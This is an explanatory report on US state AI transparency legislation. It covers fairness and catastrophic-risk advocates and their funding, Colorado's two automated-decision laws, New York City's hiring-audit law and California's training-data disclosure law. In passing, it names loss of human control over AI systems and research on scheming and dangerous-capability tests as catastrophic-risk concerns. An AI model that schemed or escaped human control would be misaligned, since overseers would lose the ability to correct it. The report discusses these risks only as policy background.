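# Fairness advocates, catastrophic-risk advocates and AI transparency bills in US state legislatures

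## Who are the two groups of advocates, and what does each mean by transparency?

Since 2024, legislators in many US states have introduced bills that would require companies to disclose information about their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Congress has passed no general AI law, so much of the US debate over AI rules has taken place in the states. Two groups of advocates have backed many of these bills. *Fairness-oriented advocates* are civil rights, labour, consumer and tech-accountability groups concerned with discrimination and other present harms of AI. *Catastrophe-oriented advocates* worry mainly about extreme harms from the most powerful models, such as help with a biological weapon or the loss of human control over a system.

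Both groups ask for transparency, but they want different disclosures. Fairness-oriented advocates want people to know when *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) has played a part in a *consequential decision* about their job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or education. ADMT is software whose scores, rankings or recommendations guide decisions about people. Catastrophe-oriented advocates want each developer of *frontier models* to publish a *safety framework*, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Frontier models are very capable general-purpose models, which state laws usually define by the amount of computation used to train them. Bills on disclosing the training data of generative AI have drawn on both groups and on copyright holders.

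### The organisations and their money

Most of the fairness-oriented organisations active in statehouses were already working on many other issues before they took up AI. SEIU California, the state council of the Service Employees International Union, represents care workers, janitors and public employees, and its concern with AI is software that schedules, monitors or dismisses them. The state affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have long experience with discrimination and privacy law. Consumer Reports, best known for testing products, has policy staff who work on state AI bills. TechEquity, a California nonprofit that studies the technology industry's effects on housing and employment, comes closest to being a specialist. Members' dues fund the union, Consumer Reports has subscribers as well as donors, and the ACLU affiliates and TechEquity rely on donations and foundation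 grants. Because this money also supports a lot of other work, it is hard to say how much the fairness side spends on AI.

The catastrophe-oriented groups are mostly younger and work largely on AI, and some of their money is easier to trace. Encode's *Donate* page lists the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Archewell Foundation and the Future of Life Institute among the nonprofit's funders. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' other employees. The Future of Life Institute also does its own advocacy, campaigning against extreme risks from technology. Its *Encode* (2025) page records a grant of $250,000. The institute's wealth comes largely from one gift by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist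 Funders* puts that gift at $665 million.

Less is public about the other two. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but that does not show who funds the project today. The Examiner's article was written to expose left-wing connections, and Encode and the Secure AI Project both responded that they work with Republicans and Democrats. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, began in July 2023 and had revenue of $718,870 that year, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. It spent $490,000 on lobbying in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*.

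These sums are modest compared with wider AI safety philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists $400 million in AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and projects $1 billion in 2026. Much of that presumably pays for research rather than work in state legislatures, but it does support experts who can draft and defend a bill.

Election money is separate, and its donors include Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards, on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million more had passed through the group to political action committees from donors it would not name. This secrecy is awkward for a group whose first listed policy issue is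 accountability and transparency. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back its main opponent, Leading the Future. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Encode's founder in 2026, puts Leading the Future's funds at $125 million.

### Where the labels fail

Encode itself started on the fairness side. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, to fight California's Proposition 25. The ballot measure would have abolished cash bail and required judges to consult an algorithm that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested or miss a court date, according to VICE's *California Bill Would Mandate Crime Prediction Algorithms Instead of Cash Bail*. Voters rejected the measure. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* says the group first worked on criminal justice and surveillance, with money from the Omidyar Network.

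Revanur told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that daily use of ChatGPT, rather than any particular argument, changed her mind about catastrophic risk. Friends had tried to persuade her and failed. She first feared that society would hand authority to biased or unreliable systems, and later that it was underestimating how capable they would become. Both fears concern delegating power to machines, which may be why she discussed an "illusory divide" between ethics and safety on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Sneha Revanur on the Social Effects of AI*.

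Economic Security California Action is even harder to place in either group. It works mainly on cash assistance and corporate power, but it co-sponsored SB 1047, California's 2024 catastrophic-risk bill, with Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill also provided for a public computing cluster, which suited the organisation's concern about concentrated wealth.

Several other groups appear at the same hearings. Copyright holders want to know whether developers trained models on their work. Performers have a related interest in their voices and faces, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* says the union's letter read like general opposition to AI that copies actors, although a later open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk. Child-safety groups, including parents who blame AI companions for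 a child's death, have become allies of Encode. Industry associations, such as the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade group TechNet, lobby against bills from both camps. Revanur attributes her side's unity to a common enemy, which she says unites people with different goals more easily than a common proposal does.

### The argument about distraction

Some fairness-oriented researchers think that catastrophe-oriented advocacy does harm. On their view, talk of human extinction draws talent, funding and attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, and delays justice for them until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. The editors of *Nature* made a version of it in 2023, urging people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI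 doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates large risks, quotes those words to dispute them.

Part of the complaint is about motive. A writer in the science magazine Undark asked why the people who profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction, and suggested that addressing a hypothetical threat would require far less sacrifice from them than addressing present harms. Some catastrophic-risk advocates have fed this suspicion. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter".

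Critics of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms reply that it depends on several causal claims, which its proponents seldom establish. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) consider how such talk supposedly raises hype and investment and gives technology executives a prominent voice in policy. For each effect, they ask whether the talk really caused it and whether it would then draw attention from present harms. They grant that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well draw attention away in this way. But many people who worry about extinction also care about present harms, and their arguments tend to add to the case for oversight. The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* makes the same general point.

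The motive argument, that catastrophic risk is a distraction that supposedly benefits AI companies, is also hard to reconcile with the fact that most large AI companies spent money to fight SB 1047 in 2024. A defender could answer that companies welcome talk of catastrophic risk and oppose only the law. That is possible, but a defender who says this concedes that a catastrophic-risk bill does not benefit the industry.

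Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how news about AI's existential risks affects public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news items about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate risks, five about its benefits or, in the control group, none. The items about existential risks raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants remained more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe throughout.

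In the second experiment, however, the existential items lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third experiment, with a larger sample, found no such effect. On balance, the evidence is against distraction among members of the public who read a few headlines. It does not cover legislatures, where committee time is scarce and a governor who has signed one AI bill may feel finished with the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as questions this study leaves open.

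### Two fields of research, by two definitions

Each camp draws many of its experts from a different research community, and Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the two communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Among authors with two or more of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links were between people in the same community.

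Other numbers in the study are less stark. By the same keyword method, 51% of those authors had a record that mixed safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the share was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so it is weak evidence that the fields depend unusually on a few people to connect them. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. This suggests a divide, but ethics research is itself scattered, with only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers connected within five steps.

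Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly ahead of ethics papers at 6.0%. Of the safety papers, 11.3% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

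Much of this follows from the definitions. Roytburg and Miller count robustness and explainability as safety, and get nearly equal totals for the two fields. Silva and Oduro confine safety to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and get about two ethics papers for every safety paper over the whole period. When they compared 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets, they agreed with 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27.3% of the safety labels. Their rules also send most work on social bias in language models to ethics, so, as they acknowledge, the lack of attention to race in safety papers is partly a result of those rules. For better evidence, they coded the vocabulary of each abstract separately, and found that only three of 254 race-focused papers described racial harm in safety terms. Only 28 of their safety papers (1.3%) dealt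 with control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk, so academic safety research is a poor proxy for what lobbyists concerned with catastrophic risk want from a bill.

### Four questions about any disclosure

Roytburg and Miller's two keyword lists both include "transparency". A legislator who hears the word from two witnesses may not notice that they want different things. For any disclosure duty, it helps to ask who must disclose what, to whom, and with what consequence.

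| | Notice of an automated decision | Published safety framework | Training data disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Usually the *deployer*, the firm or agency that uses the system on people | The *developer* that builds the frontier model | The developer of a generative AI system |
| What | That software took part in a decision, and sometimes the reasons and the data | How the company tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them | A description of the data behind the system |
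| To whom | The person affected | The public, and often a state office | The public, including copyright holders |
| With what consequence | The person may seek a correction, an appeal or a remedy for discrimination | Outsiders can compare conduct with promises, and officials can act on violations | Rights holders and researchers learn where to look further |

When a rental applicant is rejected after a screening program gives her a low score, a notice is useful to her if it arrives in time and tells her enough to dispute a mistaken record. One notice will rarely show *algorithmic discrimination* (unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group), because showing it requires comparing many decisions. Fairness-oriented advocates therefore also ask for an *impact assessment*, a written study of a system's likely harms, including bias, or for an *independent audit* by a body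 outside the company. They care about enforcement as well. A *private right of action* would let the applicant sue under the law herself instead of depending on the state attorney general to act.

Silva and Oduro note that company safety frameworks focus on the same risks, namely chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control, and that most contain no trigger for discriminatory harm. The two exceptions they found are NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Researchers, journalists, rival companies and officials read these frameworks, and they can tell whether the tests described are any good. Catastrophic-risk advocates also want some information to go to government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports whistleblower protection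 and "know-your-customer" reporting by providers of advanced models.

For these advocates, disclosure was partly a retreat from SB 1047, which would have required specific controls, including the ability to shut a model down. Its 2025 successor, SB 53, contained only transparency requirements, as the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explained. A speaker quoted on Encode's website also makes a positive case, saying that measures like transparency and incident reporting "really improve safety without meaningfully increasing restriction". Revanur concedes that many companies already published safety plans voluntarily, and thinks the real gain is that state offices learn to regulate and could act quickly later.

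### How a bill becomes law, or fails to

Legislators introduce bills, but organisations often write or promote them. In California, the legislator is formally the bill's "author" and an outside group can be its "sponsor". Revanur says that co-sponsorship let Encode attend many of the negotiations over SB 1047 and SB 53, which is more access than advocates get in most states.

A bill goes first to a policy committee, such as privacy or judiciary, and then, if it would cost the state money, to a fiscal committee. California's appropriations committees put costlier bills on a "suspense file" and decide them in bulk at one hearing, with little public explanation, so a bill can die or lose a major provision there without a recorded debate on its merits. Rules for automated decisions are vulnerable at this stage because public agencies use such systems, and regulating that use adds to the state's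 costs.

California and New York have two-year sessions, and a bill that stalls in the first year can carry over to the second. Colorado's bills expire when the annual session ends, and their supporters must start again.

After both chambers pass a bill, the governor can sign or veto it. Legislatures can override a veto, but when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's had not done so since 1979. Advocates there therefore bargain with the governor's likely objections in mind from the start. In New York, much of the bargaining happens after passage. The governor can sign a bill in exchange for an agreed *chapter amendment*, a set of changes that the legislature passes in the next session. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, was changed this way, so the text both chambers approved in 2025 is a poor guide to what developers must now do.

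## What must be disclosed under state laws on algorithmic discrimination?

Colorado has passed two laws on automated decisions, and the second replaces the first. SB 24-205, from 2024, required companies to look for algorithmic discrimination and report what they found. SB 26-189, from 2026, mostly requires them to explain individual decisions to the people affected. This is a large change for fairness advocates, because an explanation of one decision rarely shows whether a system discriminates.

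Neither law has been tested in practice. The 2024 act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature delayed it to 30 June. On 27 April a federal court blocked its enforcement with a temporary restraining order, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, after lawmakers had spent two years trying to revise the original, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The 2024 act remained law in the meantime, but the state attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright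 Tremaine.

### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers "high-risk" AI systems, those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A substantial factor is an AI output that assists in the decision and could alter its outcome, so an employer could not avoid the act just by having a person approve the software's recommendation.

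The act's central duty requires developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Because that standard is vague, the act offers an incentive to complete the paperwork and disclosures. A company that does so gets a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, which the attorney general would have to overcome in court.

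Developers must give each deployer a summary of the training data and describe the system's limitations, including risks of discrimination, and how they tested it for discrimination before selling it. They must also publish a statement that lists their types of high-risk systems and explains how they manage the risks of discrimination.

Deployers must have a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment for each system at least once a year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covers the system's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, the data it processes, the metrics used to evaluate it and the monitoring after deployment. Deployers must also check every year that each system is not causing discrimination. Firms with fewer than 50 employees can skip the programme and the assessment if they meet certain conditions, such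 as not training the system on their own data.

The public would not see these impact assessments. The attorney general can demand one, and the deployer has up to 90 days to hand it over, but the assessment is exempt from the state's open-records law. The deployer need only summarise on its website which types of high-risk systems it uses, how it manages the risks and what information it collects.

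People affected by a decision get a notice before it is made and, if it goes against them, a statement of the principal reasons. The statement must explain how and to what degree the system contributed to the decision, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. Those affected can also correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

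The most demanding disclosure is to the attorney general. A deployer that discovers that its system has caused algorithmic discrimination must report it within 90 days. A developer has the same deadline but must also warn every known deployer, and it must do both if its own testing shows that discrimination is reasonably likely to have happened. A duty to report discrimination gives companies a reason not to look for it. The annual review works against that incentive, although the act lets the company choose the review method.

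### The 2026 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not contain the term "algorithmic discrimination". It applies to automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. It does not cover advertising, routine scheduling, or tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reader.

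Developers must still give deployers documentation on intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations. They must also disclose material updates. "Known risks" could include bias, but developers no longer have to describe any testing for it.

Before using the software on someone, the deployer must give notice. A prominent link or posting near where people apply is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The act also gives people the right to correct inaccurate data and to obtain "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable.

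Some of these requirements are stronger than those in the 2024 act, which set no deadline for the explanation and did not define human review. Under the new act, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, look at the primary evidence and not simply default to the software's output. The product name and version could also help a lawyer or journalist connect complaints against several employers. But the new act drops the duty to state the principal reasons for the decision. The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations by 1 January 2027, and those rules may determine how informative the letters are.

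Under both acts, only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. A violation of the 2026 act is a deceptive trade practice, so Colorado's general consumer protection law sets the penalties. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030. The act covers employers, landlords, lenders and schools across the state, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee.

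People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the 2026 act may help them do so. It requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, and it voids contract terms that shield either from liability for its own discrimination. An applicant whose letter names the developer also learns of another company she might sue. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

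| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Uses, limitations, training data, testing for discrimination | Kept, without the testing for discrimination |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | Dropped |
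| Public statement on discrimination risks | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person where possible | Kept, but a prominent link or posting is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Kept in part: the decision and the software's role within 30 days, other details on request |
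| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept, but not for scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |
| Report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI system | Yes, unless obvious | Dropped |
| Records | Deployers keep impact assessments for three years | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years |
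| Private right of action | None | None |

Both acts treat insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms. The 2026 act exempts most decisions by health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, but not decisions about employment. It also lets lenders use the notices they must give under federal credit law if those notices contain the information the act requires.

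### One rejected applicant under both acts

Suppose a warehouse company with 400 employees buys a ranking tool from a software vendor. The tool ranks 300 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 80 applications. The company rejects the applicant ranked 212th. Both acts would cover the tool because its ranking determines which applications a person reads.

Under the 2024 act, the company would have to tell the applicant before the decision that it uses the system, what the system is for and, in plain language, what it is. After rejecting her, the company would have to give her the principal reasons, including how the ranking affected the decision and the type and source of the data used to produce it. If the tool had the wrong dates for her last job and counted a two-year gap, she could correct the dates and appeal.

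The company would already have the vendor's account of how it tested the tool for discrimination, and its own impact assessment, no more than a year old. The vendor would learn of problems from its own testing or from its customers. Neither the company nor the vendor would have to tell the attorney general about a single rejection, but either would have to report within 90 days of discovering that the tool had caused discrimination. The attorney general could also ask for the impact assessment at any time.

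Under the 2026 act, the applicant may first hear of the tool through a link on the application page. The company must send her a letter within 30 days of the rejection, describing the decision and the ranking's part in it. If she asks, it must also tell her which tool it used, what types of data about her went into it, and how to request and correct that data. So she may well find the wrong dates. She cannot demand a correction of the ranking itself, because the right to correction does not cover scores or predictions. She needs human review to get a fresh decision, and the company might argue that reviewing 220 rejected applications is not commercially reasonable.

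The company receives the vendor's documentation and keeps its own compliance records, but the act does not require either the company or the vendor to compare how different groups of applicants fared. The attorney general learns of the case only if someone complains or the office investigates.

### What a notice cannot show

Suppose that 200 of the 300 applicants are white and 100 are Black, and that the top 80 consist of 60 white and 20 Black applicants. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that advances:

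- White applicants: 60 / 200 = 30%
- Black applicants: 20 / 100 = 20%
- Ratio of the two rates: 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

US enforcement agencies have long used the *four-fifths rule* for such comparisons, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Here the ratio would reach 0.8 if 24 Black applicants had advanced instead of 20.

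Even if all 220 rejected applicants received accurate letters explaining the adverse outcome and published them, they could not work out this ratio, because the applicants who advanced receive no such letter.

Aggregate testing starts from the whole pool of applicants. It can also trace the cause of a disparity between groups. For instance, the company can remove the employment-gap measure from the tool and rank everyone again. If the disparity shrinks, the company knows to examine that measure.

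The ratio alone does not prove discrimination. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and an employer can sometimes justify a criterion that excludes more people from one group. The difference could also be due to chance. In this example, a standard test for comparing two proportions shows that a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time if the underlying rates were equal. With ten times as many applicants and the same observed rates, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Auditors therefore like to pool data from many employers, though pooling has its own problems.

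Colorado's 2024 act required an analysis of discrimination risks and an annual check, but it did not prescribe this calculation or any other statistic. A company probably could not do the check honestly without some similar comparison between groups. SB 26-189 removes the requirement to do the check.

### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The summary gives selection rates and *impact ratios* by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the Black applicants in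 the example would have an impact ratio of 0.67. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can lawfully publish a very low one and keep using the tool, although it may face a suit under other laws. The law relies on job seekers, litigants and the embarrassment of a poor result to push employers to fix or drop the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early test of whether job seekers could find any of this information. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates. The students also did not submit applications, so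 they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The study could not establish whether the 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and an outsider cannot tell which of them has to publish an audit. In this situation, which the study calls "null compliance", a missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool does not count, or is ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to emails from the researchers and Consumer Reports, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York City jobs.

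Colorado's 2026 act has a similar weakness, because the company still makes the first judgement about whether its software is covered. The act's test, "materially influence", is broader than New York's, but an applicant who sees no notice will not know whether the company used no software or used software that a lawyer thought did not matter enough. The attorney general may write rules with examples and presumptions, which would leave companies less room for such judgements.

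In the audits that employers did publish, suspiciously few impact ratios were below 0.8, only nine of the 386 in *Null Compliance*. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. It is plausible that employers withhold bad results, because a low ratio on a public website is useful evidence for a plaintiff, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the fines.

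Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the ACLU, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it appears, because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted in the 53%.

They were more worried about missing data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with complete information. The researchers calculated the range of possible ratios if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. In the warehouse example, if another 50 applicants had not given their race and all were Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 20/150 (none of the 50 advanced) to 70/150 (all of them did), and the impact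 ratio anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that putting everyone with missing data in one group is an extreme assumption. When they instead assumed that these people resembled the other applicants demographically, the figure fell to 28%.

Pooled data makes the audits even harder to interpret. City rules allow an employer to rely on data from several companies that use the same tool, so its published audit may contain little or nothing about its own hiring. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the audit provided no information about the software.

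The New York State comptroller's office audited how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The state auditors interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had already reviewed. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations.

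Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to research why it received so few complaints.

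That refusal is hard to defend, because a job seeker may not know the employer used the tool and cannot easily complain about an audit she cannot find. Since then the department has gained more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from him in general, which could eventually extend to hiring software.

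Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency, and that the agency publish them all in one place. This would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours and stopped employers from quietly overwriting last year's results. It would not help catch employers that have decided the law doesn't cover their tools. To catch them, officials must be able to ask companies how they make hiring decisions, and must actually do so.

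### California's regulators

Agencies can also impose disclosure duties under their existing power to write rules. In 2025, while California's legislature was still considering AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions, the state's civil rights and privacy regulators each adopted rules. The civil rights rules apply existing employment discrimination law to automated hiring and promotion systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. The privacy rules require businesses to notify people before using automated decision-making technology for a significant decision, give them access to information about how it was used and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with these privacy requirements.

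By July 2026, employers who screened candidates with AI in California faced an "increasingly complex compliance landscape", according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Advocates who go to an agency instead of the legislature avoid the appropriations committees and the governor's veto, but the agency can only use the powers that an earlier legislature gave it. California's privacy regulator acts under a statute about personal information, and its notice and access rights are closer to Colorado's 2026 act than to the duty of care that Colorado abandoned.

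## What do training data disclosure laws require, and who wants them?

Training data disclosure laws require developers to tell the public about the data used to train a generative AI system when they release it, whereas the rules on automated decisions apply later, when a company uses software to make decisions about someone. California has required this disclosure since January 2026 under AB 2013, which xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is trying to overturn in court. New York's legislature has passed a similar bill. A more demanding California bill, AB 412, would have let copyright holders ask about individual works, but it died in August 2026.

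### California's twelve topics

Assembly member Jacqui Irwin wrote AB 2013, and Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024). The law covers generative AI systems released since 1 January 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. Developers must post a summary of the training data on their websites before releasing a system and before each substantial modification, such as retraining that materially changes performance. A company that substantially modifies another firm's model also counts as a developer. The law does not exempt small companies or models with downloadable weights.

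The summary must cover twelve topics, which Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out:

| Topic | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Sources | Where the datasets came from, or who owns them |
| Purpose | What the data does for the system |
| Size | The number of data points, with ranges allowed, and estimates for datasets that keep changing |
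| Content | The kinds of data in the datasets |
| Intellectual property | Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain |
| Acquisition | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
| Personal information | Whether the datasets contain any |
| Aggregate consumer information | Whether the datasets contain any |
| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
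| Collection dates | When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues |
| First use | When the developer first used the datasets |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used machine-generated data |

Several of these are yes-or-no questions. A developer that copied much of the public web can truthfully answer that its data includes copyrighted material, but that doesn't tell a novelist whether her novel was used. The law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires a "high-level summary" and introduces the topics with "including, but not limited to". Developers therefore have a list of subjects to cover but little guidance on how much to write about each.

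AB 2013 has narrow exemptions for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and national security or defence systems available only to a federal entity. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. An Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, and the state's Department of Justice has asked for money from that law's fund to do so.

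### What OpenAI and xAI published

OpenAI's statement groups its training data into a few broad sources: public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. According to Popular AI, xAI's statement also uses broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings might find the name of a source and a range of dates to investigate, but she would not find a list of works, because AB 2013 does not require one.

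The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and campaign group that supports the law, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that several leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were working to comply.

The companies are not solely to blame for how little their statements disclose. "Public internet data" is a poor description of where the data came from, but it is arguably a high-level one. Developers have good reason to stop there unless the attorney general or a court insists on more, because extra detail could help rivals and plaintiffs.

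### Copyright, bias and hazards

People who want training data disclosed have at least three different uses for it, and they need different amounts of detail.

Copyright holders need to know about individual works. A stalled New York bill on journalism, A 8595, would have required developers to account for every web address they took material from, according to the Reason Foundation's *New York’s stalled AI bill would have blurred the line*, which opposed the bill. How a developer obtained a work can matter too. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal court held in 2025 that training a model on books was fair use, but that downloading and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement fund for authors, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) recounts. Under that ruling, a summary that named a pirate library as a source would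 be very useful to an author's lawyer, so a developer would prefer a vaguer description such as "third-party material".

Researchers who study bias would want to know which languages and dialects the data contains, which groups appear in the images and how often, and who labelled them. They rarely need to find a particular book or picture. California told the appeals court that the summaries it requires help people assess where a system's biases might come from. That is plausible when a developer names a public dataset, because a researcher can download it and count what it contains, but much less plausible when the developer names only a category. Even good information about the data would not show whether a hiring tool discriminates, since impact ratios are calculated from the tool's results.

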